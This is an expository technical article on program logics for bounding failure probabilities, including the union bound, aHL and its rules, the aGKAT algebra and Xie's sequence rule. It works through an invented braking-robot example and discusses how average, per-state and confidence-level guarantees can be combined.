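# Program logics for adding up failure probabilities in probabilistic verification

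## What it means to total failure probabilities over a program

Probabilistic verification proves facts about systems whose behaviour is partly random. Often the goal is to prove an upper bound on the *failure probability*, the probability that a run ends in a state that violates a stated requirement. Most systems consist of several steps or components, and engineers usually know something about each one separately, for instance that a camera misreads one scene in a hundred. Verification tools combine these figures into a total for the whole system. The tools differ a good deal in how low a total they give and in what each component must guarantee before they apply.

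Testing the whole system instead works badly when failures are rare. *Probabilistic relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) notes that a robot's low-probability outputs seldom turn up, which makes testing difficult. If a robot fails in one run out of 500, a tester who watches 100 runs has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

### A robot that must stop

Most of what follows uses a small invented example. A robot drives towards an obstacle, and its camera labels what lies ahead. If the label is right, the robot brakes. If the label is wrong, only a backup sensor can stop the robot. Fog makes both the camera and the backup sensor less reliable.

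```
# at the start: an obstacle is ahead
weather := fog with probability 0.1, else clear

if weather = clear:  label := wrong with probability 0.01, else right
if weather = fog:    label := wrong with probability 0.10, else right

if label = right:                                    # brake
    stopped := no with probability 0.002, else yes
else:                                                # backup sensor
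    if weather = clear:  stopped := no with probability 0.05, else yes
    if weather = fog:    stopped := no with probability 0.20, else yes

# requirement: stopped = yes
```

Failure means that the robot does not stop. The random draw models a physical component, the camera, and its probability must come from outside the program, typically from measurement.

### Random programs

A *state* assigns one value to each of the program's variables. An ordinary program, if it halts, takes a starting state to a single final state, while a random program takes it to a probability distribution over final states (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020, *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*). Running the robot program draws one of eight possible final states (two kinds of weather, two labels, stopped or not). The state "clear, right, stopped" has probability 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 0.889.

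*An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) defines the distribution for a whole program from the distributions for its parts, with a rule for each construct. For two steps in sequence, the result is the sum of the distributions that the second step produces from each state the first step can leave behind, each weighted by the probability of reaching that state. With finitely many states, each step is a matrix whose rows sum to 1, and running two steps in sequence means multiplying their matrices. For an `if`, the program checks the condition in its current state and follows one branch, so no single run of the robot program uses both the brake and the backup sensor.

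Under the definition above, a run that never finishes does not count as a failure, because it never reaches a final state that could violate anything. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) works through a toy program that returns the right answer with probability 5/8, returns the wrong one with probability 1/4 and loops forever with probability 1/8. Its failure probability is therefore 1/4. Ignoring endless runs does no harm for the robot program, which has no loops, but for a real controller that might freeze, someone has to prove separately that it halts. This is sometimes easy even when an endless run is conceivable. For example, a loop that tosses a fair coin until it shows 1 halts with probability 1, after two tosses on average.

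### Events, conditional probability and independence

An *event* is a set of outcomes, such as all final states in which the label is wrong, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes. The *conditional probability* of A given B is the share of B's probability in which A also happens:

Pr[A | B] = Pr[A and B] / Pr[B].

The figures in the robot program are all conditional. For example, 0.10 is the probability of a wrong label given fog. Averaged over the weather, the probability of a wrong label is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. Fog and a wrong label occur together with probability 0.01, so the probability of fog given a wrong label is 0.01 / 0.019, or about 0.53, compared with 0.1 over all runs.

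Two events are *independent* if Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B], which means that learning that B happened doesn't change the probability of A. Fog and a wrong label are not independent, since fog raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.019 to 0.10. The backup sensor also gets worse in fog, so learning of a wrong label raises the probability that the backup sensor fails too, even if the two devices share no wiring or code. Dahlqvist and colleagues note that theorists typically assume a random number generator whose draws are independent. That assumption is reasonable for a random number generator, but assuming independence for physical components that work in the same weather needs a separate argument.

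### Hoare triples and proof rules

Reasoning about a program piece by piece requires a standard way to state what each piece achieves. The usual one comes from a 1969 article by Tony Hoare. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea back to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing suggested that programmers write down "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually".

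A *Hoare triple*, written {P} S {Q}, consists of a *precondition* P, a program S and a *postcondition* Q. The triple is true if every run of S that starts in a state satisfying P and finishes ends in a state satisfying Q. One of Hoare's examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its precondition is "true", which allows y = 0. When y = 0, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds, for the same reason that endless runs do not count as failures above.

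A *proof rule* states which triples may be inferred from which others. Logicians write the premises above a line and the conclusion below it. Hoare's rule for running two programs in sequence is

```
{P} S1 {R}      {R} S2 {Q}
--------------------------
      {P} S1; S2 {Q}
```

Anyone who has proved the two upper triples can conclude the lower one without looking at the code again. S1 must establish the same condition R that S2 requires. For a robot with a perfect camera and a perfect brake, R would be "the label is right". Another of Hoare's rules allows a stronger assumption at the start or a weaker claim at the end, which helps when the conditions of two components don't match exactly. A *program logic* is a set of such rules, ideally with a proof that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

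The triple {obstacle ahead} camera {label is right} is false for the real camera, because a few runs end with a wrong label. A logic for random programs therefore has to include a probability somewhere. Den Hartog and de Vink's 2002 proof system, which Apt and Olderog describe, puts it in the conditions, so that a postcondition can state that x = 2 holds with probability 1/3. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) keeps the conditions as ordinary statements about a single state and attaches a number β to the whole triple. The triple then means that, from every starting state that satisfies P, the program ends in violation of Q with probability at most β. The camera step begins after the weather draw, so fog is among its starting states, and the smallest β that works for the camera is 0.10 rather than the average of 0.019.

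### The union bound

Once each component has a failure probability, the simplest way to combine them is the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

```
Pr[A or B] = Pr[A] + Pr[B and not A]     (these two cases cannot overlap)
           ≤ Pr[A] + Pr[B]               ("B and not A" is a part of B)
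```

The same argument extends to more events, one at a time. The bound is popular largely because its proof uses no information about how A and B are related. One team can study the camera and another the brake, and they can add their results without discussing what the two devices have in common. A designer who wants the total failure probability of five components to be at most 0.05 can also use the bound to ask each supplier for a component that fails with probability at most 0.01.

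The price is that the sum may be too high. How much too high depends on the overlap. Aguirre and colleagues start from the exact formula,

Pr[A or B] = Pr[A] + Pr[B] − Pr[A and B],

and point out that the plain sum loses precision when the last term is large. Take two steps that each fail with probability 0.1. The total is then 0.2 minus the probability that both fail, and a few lines of code can produce quite different totals.

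Suppose a program draws a whole number r uniformly from 1 to 10, and its first step fails when r = 1. If the second step fails when r = 2, the two steps never fail together, and the total probability that at least one fails is 0.2. If the second step also fails when r = 1, the steps always fail together and the total is 0.1. If the second step instead draws a new number independently from the same range and fails when that number is 1, both steps fail together with probability 0.01 and the total is 0.19.

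All three programs have the same component figures, so no method that uses only those figures can guarantee a total below 0.2. The union bound is *tight*, meaning that some system that fits the assumptions reaches it. Proving a smaller bound requires further knowledge about how the failures are related.

Knowing that steps fail independently lowers the total only slightly when the sum of their failure probabilities is small. For two steps that each fail with probability 0.1, the total drops from 0.2 to 0.19, and for two steps at 0.001 each, it drops from 0.002 to 0.001999. Independence helps more when the sum is large. Ten steps at 0.1 each add up to 1, which is a trivial bound, since no probability exceeds 1, while the total for ten independent steps is about 0.65. Dependence does not by itself make the sum too high, because failures that never coincide are strongly dependent and their sum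 is exact.

### A first total for the robot

A naive total for the robot takes the worst figure for each component and adds:

0.10 (camera in fog) + 0.002 (brake) + 0.20 (backup sensor in fog) = 0.302.

This bound is valid because the robot fails to stop only if the brake or the backup sensor has failed, so every failing run falls under at least one of the three events in the sum. It also holds in any weather, because each figure is the component's worst-case failure probability.

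As an estimate, though, 0.302 is far too high. The sum counts every wrong label as a failure, although the backup sensor still stops the robot at least four times out of five. It includes the failure probabilities of both the brake and the backup sensor, although each run uses only one of them. It also applies the fog figures to every run, although nine runs out of ten are clear. All of these facts can be read off the program text, and none of them is about independence. Later sections total the same robot's failure probabilities in other ways that can take such facts into account.

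### Where the tools come from

The tools for adding up failure probabilities over a program developed in separate communities. The mathematical groundwork comes largely from Dexter Kozen. Dahlqvist and colleagues credit his 1985 paper with proposing to model random programs with loops as maps from states to distributions. McIver and Morgan, in work that Apt and Olderog date to 2005, replaced yes-or-no preconditions with expected values and allowed programs to mix random draws with choices that follow no known probability. Model checking, which explores the states of a finite model automatically, dates from the early 1980s, and its probabilistic branch produced tools such as PRISM, whose version 4.0 appeared in 2011. *Caesar* (2026), which presents a current verifier for probabilistic programs, cites both PRISM and Kozen's early logic. Cryptographers needed to compare two random programs.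 *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) recounts how Benton's 2004 logic for pairs of ordinary programs led to a probabilistic version in 2009, and a 2013 journal article extended that version to differential privacy, the guarantee that a program's output hardly changes when its database changes slightly. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), the proof assistant EasyCrypt, which came out of this work, also supports logics for bounding the probability of a single event. Barthe and Grégoire, who helped develop the 2009 logic, also helped develop the union-bound logic published in 2016. In 2024 Aguirre and colleagues introduced error credits, which represent an allowed probability of failure that a proof can divide, save and use up. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) extended them to programs that sample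 from continuous distributions.

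## Getting a first total with the union-bound logic

The robot's total of 0.302 came from adding worst-case figures by hand. In 2016, Barthe and colleagues published a union-bound logic called aHL (for approximate Hoare logic), which turns such additions into proof rules. A proof in aHL can follow the program's branches, which lowers the robot's total to 0.102 without new measurements.

### Judgments with an index

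A *judgment* in aHL is a Hoare triple with a failure bound β attached:

⊢β {P} S {Q}

The bound β, called the *index*, must hold from every state that satisfies P, so the camera's judgment is ⊢0.10 {obstacle ahead} camera {label = right}.

Keeping probabilities out of P and Q makes proofs simple, because reasoning about these conditions works just as it does for a program without randomness, and the index needs only arithmetic. However, no condition can then state that the label is right with probability 0.981 or that two variables are independent, and Barthe and colleagues acknowledge that aHL doesn't support arguments from independence. In 2018, Barthe and colleagues embedded aHL in a richer logic, Ellora, whose conditions describe whole distributions and can therefore express independence.

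### The rules

| Rule | What it covers | Index of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | one step without randomness | 0 |
| Sampling | one random draw | highest probability, over the allowed starting states, that the drawn value violates Q |
| Sequence | S1, then S2 | β1 + β2 |
| Conditional | the two branches of an `if` | the larger of β1 and β2 |
| Loop | at most k rounds of a body with index β | k × β |
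| Weakening | a stronger P or a weaker Q | β or anything higher |
| Conjunction | two postconditions of the same program | β1 + β2 |
| Case split | two preconditions of the same program | the larger of β1 and β2 |

The conditional and case-split rules require two equal indices. If they differ, the weakening rule can first raise the smaller index to match the larger, as Gomes, Baillot and Gaboardi (2025) point out in *A Kleene Algebra with Tests for Union Bound Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*.

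Probabilities enter a proof only through the sampling rule. Whoever writes the proof chooses what to claim about each draw, and each claim adds the probability that it is false to the bound on failure. For a yes-or-no draw, they can claim "yes" and add the probability of "no", claim "no" and add the probability of "yes", or claim nothing and add nothing. Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018), in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, built a tool that searches through such options automatically.

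*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) justifies the sum in the sequence rule in terms of success. After S1, the intermediate condition R holds with probability at least 1 − β1. From any state where R holds, S2 fails to establish Q with probability at most β2. So Q holds at the end with probability at least 1 − β1 − β2. The two failures need not be independent, but β2 must be a *per-state guarantee*, a bound that holds from every state satisfying R.

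This requirement is easy to overlook. For example, the program that draws r from 1 to 10 has a first step that fails when r = 1 and a second step that fails when r = 2. Each step fails in a tenth of all runs, but the second step's index from states with r ≠ 1 is 1, not 0.1, because those states include r = 2, where the step is certain to fail. A useful proof excludes both bad values at the draw. The draw then has index 0.2 for the claim "r is neither 1 nor 2", and both steps have index 0. The next section covers components that have only an average guarantee.

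Taking the larger index for an `if` is safe only when both branches start from the same claims. Smith and colleagues give an example of what otherwise goes wrong. A program tosses a fair coin x and then sets y to 0 in either branch, although the requirement is y > 0. For the branch where x is true, someone could claim at the toss that x is false, with a failure probability of 0.5. This claim contradicts the branch condition, and anything follows from a contradiction, including y > 0. The opposite claim does the same for the other branch. Each branch then has a valid proof with index 0.5, but the program always fails. aHL prevents this by requiring both branches to use the same claim about the toss.

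The conjunction rule adds the failure bounds of two postconditions, such as "r ≠ 1" and "r ≠ 2", because they can fail in different runs. When both concern the same draw, applying the sampling rule directly to the combined condition never gives a larger bound than the conjunction rule and can give a smaller one.

The loop rule requires a whole-number counter that starts at k or less and is certain to drop in every round. The loop must end by the time the counter reaches zero. If k is 20 and the loop body has index 0.001, the whole loop gets index 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. A later section covers very long loops and loops with no fixed limit.

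### The robot's total

The lowest total for the robot comes from claiming nothing about the weather and claiming that the label is right:

```
{obstacle ahead}
  weather draw              0        no claim about the weather
{obstacle ahead}
  camera                    0.10     larger of 0.01 (clear) and 0.10 (fog)
{label = right}
  brake or backup sensor    0.002    only the brake branch can run
{stopped = yes}
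                            0.102    total
```

In the last step, the precondition "label = right" contradicts the condition for entering the backup branch, so that branch gets index 0. The larger of 0.002 and 0 is 0.002. This step removes the 0.20 that the naive sum included for the backup sensor.

Other intermediate claims lead to other valid totals. One treats fog itself as a failure, which adds 0.1 to the total at the weather draw but means we can use the camera's clear-weather figure. Another ignores the label and relies on whichever device stops the robot.

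| Claim about the weather | Claim about the label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| none | right | 0 + 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.102 |
| clear | right | 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.112 |
| clear | none | 0.1 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| none | none | 0 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |

None of these proofs reduces the index to account for the backup sensor catching most of the camera's mistakes. The run in which there is fog, the label is wrong and the backup sensor fails has probability 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002. A proof has to exclude this run because it ends in failure, and it can do so only at one of the three draws. Excluding fog adds 0.1 to the index, excluding a wrong label in fog adds 0.10, and excluding a backup failure in fog adds 0.20. No rule multiplies two indices or lowers one, so every aHL proof about this program ends with an index of at least 0.10, and 0.102 is close to the best possible.

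Smith and colleagues mention a way around this for a smaller example. If two fair coins must both show heads, the requirement fails with probability 0.75, but separate claims about the coins give a bound of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rewriting the program so that one statement draws both coins at once lets the sampling rule give 0.75. For the robot, though, we would have to work out the joint distribution of the weather, the label and the backup sensor by hand, which is most of the work the logic was supposed to save.

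### Counting the budget in an ordinary variable

Barthe and colleagues also show how to translate an aHL proof into a proof in ordinary Hoare logic. The translation adds a *ghost variable*, a variable that exists only for the sake of the proof, and uses it to count how much of the failure budget the proof has spent. It also replaces every random draw with a non-random step that simply makes the claimed condition true and adds the claim's cost to the ghost variable. The robot program becomes

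```
spent := 0
weather := clear or fog                        # either may happen; costs nothing
if weather = clear:  label := right;  spent := spent + 0.01
if weather = fog:    label := right;  spent := spent + 0.10
stopped := yes;  spent := spent + 0.002        # the brake branch

# to prove: stopped = yes and spent ≤ 0.102
```

No probabilities remain, so a verifier for ordinary programs can check the result. The conditional rule's maximum needs no special treatment, because the postcondition has to hold both in clear weather, where `spent` ends at 0.012, and in fog, where it ends at 0.102. The translation cannot record that fog is rare.

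### A published proof: report-noisy-max

The main examples in the 2016 paper come from differential privacy. *Report-noisy-max* is an algorithm that picks a good candidate from a finite set R, say the most common diagnosis in a hospital's records, while revealing little about any one record. It computes a quality score for each candidate, adds random noise to each score and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. The noise sometimes makes a worse candidate win, but Barthe and colleagues prove that the winner's true score is rarely far below the highest true score.

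The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially unlikely. With parameter ε, the size of the noise exceeds (1/ε) × log(2/β) with probability less than β, where log is the natural logarithm. The algorithm sets this parameter to ε/2.

The proof gives each candidate an equal share β/|R| of the budget, where |R| is the number of candidates. By the sampling rule, one candidate's noise then stays within

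E = (2/ε) × log(2|R|/β)

except with probability β/|R|. The loop handles one candidate per round, so the number of candidates left serves as the counter that the loop rule needs. The condition that each round preserves is that all noisy scores so far lie within E of the true ones. After |R| rounds the index is |R| × β/|R| = β.

The rest involves no randomness. If every noisy score is within E of the true score, then for any candidate r

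```
true score of winner ≥ noisy score of winner − E
                     ≥ noisy score of r − E          (the winner has the highest noisy score)
                     ≥ true score of r − 2E
```

So, except with probability β, the winner falls short of the best candidate by at most 2E, or (4/ε) × log(2|R|/β). With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 33 for 100 candidates and about 52 for 10,000. Splitting β among a hundred times as many candidates raises the bound by only a little over half, because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm. This is a large part of why union bounds work so well for algorithms of this kind, where accepting a slightly larger error makes failure much less likely. A camera with a fixed error rate doesn't become more reliable if we accept a slightly vaguer label.

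The error often appears without the factor 2, as (4/ε) × log(|R|/β), and Gomes and colleagues use the matching shorter bound on the noise when they redo the proof. That bound is correct for continuous noise, but it can fail for the noise in the 2016 paper, which takes only whole-number values. With ε = 1 and β = 0.4, the bound would limit the probability of noise larger than 0.92 in magnitude to 0.4. Whole-number noise exceeds 0.92 in magnitude whenever it isn't zero, which happens with probability 0.54.

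The same paper uses a rule for external calls, discussed in a later section, to verify algorithms that answer an outside party's questions one at a time.

### A slightly lower sum for sequences

The sequence rule adds β2 in full, even though the second step's index matters only if the first step succeeds. In *On lightweight Hoare logic of probabilistic programs* (2023), Xie proposed a sequence rule that accounts for this and has the index β1 + β2 − β1β2.

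To prove it, let p be the probability that S1 ends in violation of R, so that p ≤ β1. If R fails, assume the worst, namely that Q fails too. Then

```
Pr[Q fails] ≤ p + (1 − p) × β2
            = β2 + p × (1 − β2)
            ≤ β2 + β1 × (1 − β2)        (because p ≤ β1 and β2 ≤ 1)
            = β1 + β2 − β1β2
```

The condition β2 ≤ 1 matters in practice because repeated addition in aHL can push an index above 1. With β1 = β2 = 2, the formula would give 0, so anyone using the rule should first cap every index at 1.

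The result is the same as for two independent failures, but the proof doesn't assume independence. It uses only the per-state guarantee that the original sequence rule already requires. In the earlier example, two steps that each fail in a tenth of all runs reach a total of 0.2. This doesn't contradict the rule, because the second step there had no per-state guarantee of 0.1.

Xie also proved that the new bound is tight. For two coins that must both show heads, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the exact probability of failure. The conjunction rule can't subtract a similar term, because "r ≠ 1" and "r ≠ 2" actually fail with a total probability of 0.2.

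For two steps, the rule gives a bound that is β1β2 smaller than the sum β1 + β2. For n steps with the same index β, applying the rule repeatedly gives 1 − (1 − β)^n. This formula appears again later, for chains of driving scenarios.

| Steps | Plain sum | Xie's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: 0.10, then 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.1018 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.001 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |

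In the middle row, the rule replaces a useless bound with a true statement about a system that may well fail more often than not. In the bottom row, where the system might be good enough to deploy, it barely changes the bound. Using the rule takes no extra work, but it doesn't solve the robot's main problem, which is that the total still counts every wrong label as a failure.

### An algebraic version that can multiply

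Gomes and colleagues recast aHL as an algebra, which they call approximate guarded Kleene algebra with tests (aGKAT). Programs become expressions that a prover can rewrite using equations, much as in school algebra. The basic statement, c ◁ β, means that from any starting state the program c finishes successfully with probability at most β. An expression can contain tests, and a run that doesn't pass a test stops there without success. The judgment ⊢β {P} S {Q} turns into

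P · S · (not Q) ◁ β

because the runs that pass both tests are exactly those that start in P and end in violation of Q. All of aHL's rules then follow from the axioms, apart from the assignment and sampling rules, which depend on what the individual steps do.

The algebra can also prove bounds that aHL can't. One of its axioms is that c1 ◁ β1 and c2 ◁ β2 together imply c1 · c2 ◁ β1 × β2. This axiom bounds the probability of the robot's run through fog, a wrong label and a failed backup sensor by its true value, 0.002, while any aHL proof gives a bound of at least 0.10. Similarly, if a program runs c1 with probability q and c2 otherwise, the algebra gives the weighted average q × β1 + (1 − q) × β2, while aHL gives the larger of β1 and β2.

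aGKAT can also handle some loops that aHL's loop rule doesn't cover. In one example from Gomes and colleagues, a program rolls a fair three-sided die with faces 0, 1 and 2 until it shows something other than 0. If ending on 1 counts as a failure, the true failure probability is 1/2. aHL's loop rule doesn't apply because it needs a counter that is certain to drop, and any number of zeros can come up in a row. In aGKAT, unrolling the loop once gives a bound of 2/3, and unrolling it twice gives 5/9. Further unrolling brings the bound arbitrarily close to 1/2, but no single derivation within the system reaches 1/2 exactly.

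## Checking that each component's guarantee can be added

The rules above, including those that multiply, require bounds that hold from every allowed starting state. Figures for components often don't meet this requirement. A measured error rate, for example, is an average over the inputs the testers used, and adding it can give a total far too low.

### What the sequence rule assumes

When aHL's sequence rule adds the indices of two steps, S1 and S2, the second index β2 must hold from every state that satisfies the intermediate condition R. It isn't enough for β2 to bound S2's average failure probability over these states, because S1's judgment doesn't specify how often each one occurs. Suppose S2 fails with probability above β2 from one state satisfying R. If S1 always ends in this state, it has index 0, yet the whole program fails with probability above 0 + β2. The union-bound logic in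 *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations*, for programs that can take other programs as inputs, has the same requirement.

If S2's guarantee has a precondition, R must imply it. For example, the brake's manufacturer might promise a failure probability of 0.002 only at speeds up to 2 metres per second. The camera's postcondition, "the label is right", implies nothing about speed, so the robot's total of 0.102 no longer follows. The frame rule that Barthe and colleagues include in aHL can supply the missing condition. Under this rule, a condition that holds before a step still holds after it if the step changes none of the condition's variables. The camera doesn't change the speed, so a robot that starts within the limit is still within it when it brakes. If the robot starts above the limit in one run out of 100, the total goes up by 0.01.

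### A reliable camera that always fails

Suppose a team tests the camera on 10,000 photographs and it mislabels 100, all showing a low sun. Its average failure probability over these photographs is 0.01. In the finished robot, a route planner runs before the camera. The planner always finds a route, so its index is 0, but it picks the shortest route, which leads straight into the evening sun. Adding the two figures gives 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, but the camera mislabels every image it receives on that route.

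Both component figures are correct, but 0.01 can't be used as the camera's aHL index, because the planner can end in states from which the camera is certain to fail. With the precondition "a route exists", the camera's index is therefore 1. With the stronger precondition "no low sun in view", it could be 0, but then the planner would have to establish that condition.

### Averages over the inputs that really arrive

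A guarantee on a component's average failure probability can be used in the sum if the average is over the distribution of states that reach the component when the program runs. That average is the component's failure probability within the system, and the union bound adds these probabilities.

The robot's camera always runs just after the weather is drawn, so the probability of fog when it runs is 0.1, and its average failure probability of 0.019 is computed over the right distribution. The robot fails to stop only if the label is wrong or a device fails after a right label. Its failure probability is therefore at most 0.019 + 0.002 = 0.021, about a fifth of the 0.102 bound from aHL. aHL can't express this argument, but Ellora, the richer logic of Barthe and colleagues, can. In Ellora, the precondition gives fog a probability of 0.1, and the postcondition gives a wrong label a probability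 of at most 0.019.

Xie's formula, β1 + β2 − β1β2, can underestimate the failure probability when used with such averages. For the earlier program that draws r from 1 to 10, and whose two steps fail at r = 1 and r = 2, it gives 0.19 instead of the true 0.2. This is because the second average includes the runs in which the first step has already failed. The first step succeeds for nine values of r, and the second fails for one of them, a failure probability of 1/9. With 1/9 in place of 0.1 for β2, the formula gives 0.1 + 1/9 − 0.1/9 = 0.2. An average over all runs can therefore be used only with the sum, while an average over the runs in which the first step succeeded can also be used with Xie's formula.

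### When operation differs from testing

The weather in which the robot works may not match the weather in the tests. Suppose each input is at most ρ times as likely in operation as in testing, and write f(x) for the component's failure probability on input x. Then

```
average in operation = sum over x of  Pr_operation[x] × f(x)
                     ≤ sum over x of  ρ × Pr_test[x] × f(x)
                     = ρ × average in testing
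                     ≤ ρβ
```

If the probability of fog triples to 0.3, then ρ = 3 and the camera's bound rises from 0.019 to 0.057. The true average failure probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037. The bound is exact when every failure lies among the inputs whose share grew by the full factor ρ. This happens with the route planner, which raises the share of low-sun images from 1% to 100%, so ρ = 100 and ρβ = 1. If operation includes inputs that never occurred in testing, no finite ρ exists. Bounding the change in distribution by ρ is a special case of (ε, δ)-closeness, with ρ = e^ε and δ = 0, which a later section covers.

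The functional safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that test inputs and operational inputs have the same distribution. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated how a difference between the two distributions affects the failure bound for nuclear reactor shutdown systems, which must respond to several classes of demand. They found that a bound from failure-free tests is multiplied by the largest ratio of operational to test frequency in any class. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests support an upper bound of about 0.001 on the failure probability at 95% confidence, but only 6 of these tests come from the rarest class. If that class's share of demands rises from 0.002 to 0.102, the ratio is 51 and the bound becomes 0.051. A direct numerical calculation gives 0.040.

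Extra tests can prevent much of this increase. If any one class gains 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of at most about 2.3 with 300 more tests in the rarest class, and not at all with 300 more in each of the five classes. However, the calculation assumes that the failure rate within a class stays the same. For example, testers who photographed only light fog can't correct for dense fog from the overall frequency of fog.

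### From an average to a per-state bound

The figure ρβ is still an average, so aHL can't use it as an index. Markov's inequality is one way to convert it into a probability bound. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most β, it reaches t or more with probability at most β/t, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above β.

Here the quantity is f(x), and an input is "bad" if f(x) is at least t. Bad inputs have a total probability of at most β/t, and on every other input the component fails with probability below t. A proof can therefore exclude bad inputs at the random draw that produces them, for β/t, and then give the component an index of t. The total is t + β/t, and its lowest value is 2√β, at t = √β, because

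t + β/t − 2√β = (√t − √(β/t))² ≥ 0.

For β = 0.0001, the best choice is t = 0.01. Excluding bad inputs adds 0.01 and the component adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.02, which is 200 times the original average. For the camera's average of 0.019, the conversion gives about 0.28, which is worse than using its fog figure of 0.10. Once β reaches 0.25, the result is 1 or more, so it carries no information.

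Markov's inequality gives a bound this large because it uses only the average. The bound is much smaller for a deterministic component, which either always fails on a given input or never does. Excluding the inputs on which it fails adds β to the failure bound, and its index on the remaining inputs is 0. A neural network that always gives the same label to the same image is deterministic in this sense, provided that the program's state contains the image and not just the weather. The probability of the excluded inputs must still be their probability in operation. If only test frequencies are available, the bounds become 2√(ρβ) in general and ρβ for a deterministic component.

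Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, convert average error rates into bounds that hold at every point by estimating how much the error rate varies. They study a car that must detect an obstacle and brake, and divide its distance from the obstacle into bins. Test data give an interval for the average detection rate in each bin, but their model, an interval MDP, requires an interval that holds at every distance in the bin. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin. In a simulation with known detection rates, the resulting range of safety probabilities contained the measured value at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. The method assumes that the true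 detection rate varies no more within a bin than the fitted curve does.

### Confidence levels

A bound from test data comes with a confidence level. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that survives 4,602 representative demands without a failure. This supports a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% confidence, because a system with a failure probability of 0.001 would pass that many tests with probability 0.999^4602, or about 0.01.

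The 0.001 bounds the probability that a future run of the system fails, whereas the 1% bounds the probability that a system that fails more often than that passes every test by luck. The two are easy to confuse, and *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking whether compilers preserve the behaviour of neural networks, explicitly warns that its error bounds are not the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. If a company tests 100 designs, each with a failure probability just above 0.001, about one will pass all 4,602 tests, and its certificate is certain to be false.

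If component bounds hold only with some confidence, adding them requires a separate union bound on the probability that at least one of them is false. If ten bounds each have 95% confidence, each is false with probability up to 0.05, so at least one is false with probability up to 0.5. The total failure probability computed from them has only 50% confidence, or about 60% if the ten sets of test data are independent. Without assuming independence, each bound needs 99.5% confidence for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence. In general, k bounds have a joint confidence of at least 1 − α if each has confidence 1 − α/k, and α can also be split unevenly among them.

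Cleaveland and colleagues divide α in this way among their bins. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide it among regions of a program's input space and fix the maximum number of regions before seeing any data. They also point out that their certificates hold only for the stated input distribution. Estimating that distribution from data, or estimating ρ, also requires a share of α.

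Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra tests. If no test fails, establishing a bound of β at confidence 1 − α takes about ln(1/α)/β tests, where ln is the natural logarithm. For β = 0.001, going from 95% to 99.5% confidence cuts α by a factor of ten and raises the number of tests from about 3,000 to about 5,300. Cutting β by the same factor would take ten times as many tests.

### Merging the two numbers

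Engineers often want a single failure probability to use in a larger calculation. When regulators assessed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain in the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that its software-based protection system met the original target of 0.0001, so the safety case used 0.001 instead. Bishop and colleagues ask how to handle the remaining doubt about such a figure, and whether being "sufficiently confident" in it means treating it as true.

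One answer is to add the two numbers. The bound is false with probability at most α, and if it is true, the next run fails with probability at most β. By the union bound, the probability of a false bound or a failed run is at most α + β, which is 0.011 in the example with 4,602 tests. This probability covers both the collection of the test data and the run, so it applies to repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new data and a single run. It is not the failure rate of the one system in service, which might fail every time if its bound is false.

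For the same reason, α counts only once when the same system runs repeatedly. Over 1,000 runs, the merged figure is α + 1,000β, because adding α + β for each run would count the same doubt 1,000 times.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, combine the numbers in a different sense, treating both as degrees of an expert's belief. Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, so the expert's probability of failure on the next demand is below x + y − xy. This bound applies to the system in service, but only if the expert actually holds that belief about it. Turning a 99% figure from a test into such a belief requires some judgement of how likely the system was to be good before the test.

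To support a merged figure of 0.001 by arguing for 0.0001, an expert needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. For a requirement of 0.00001, the expert would need more than 99.999%, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt anyone could credibly assert. The merged figure is high mostly because it assumes certain failure whenever the claim is wrong. If an expert with 99% confidence in 0.001 could also rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the merged figure would fall from 0.011 to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such an assumption harder to defend.

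### Which tools accept which guarantee

The table includes expectation-based logics, which assign a number to every state and propagate these numbers backwards through the program. The next section covers these logics.

| Form of guarantee | Tools that accept it directly | Cost of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Bound β from every allowed state | aHL and its higher-order version, aGKAT, Ellora | none |
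| Separate bound for each state | expectation-based logics, interval MDPs | for aHL, the largest of the bounds |
| Average β over the inputs that really arrive | Ellora, or a plain sum by hand | for per-state tools, 2√β, or β if the component is deterministic |
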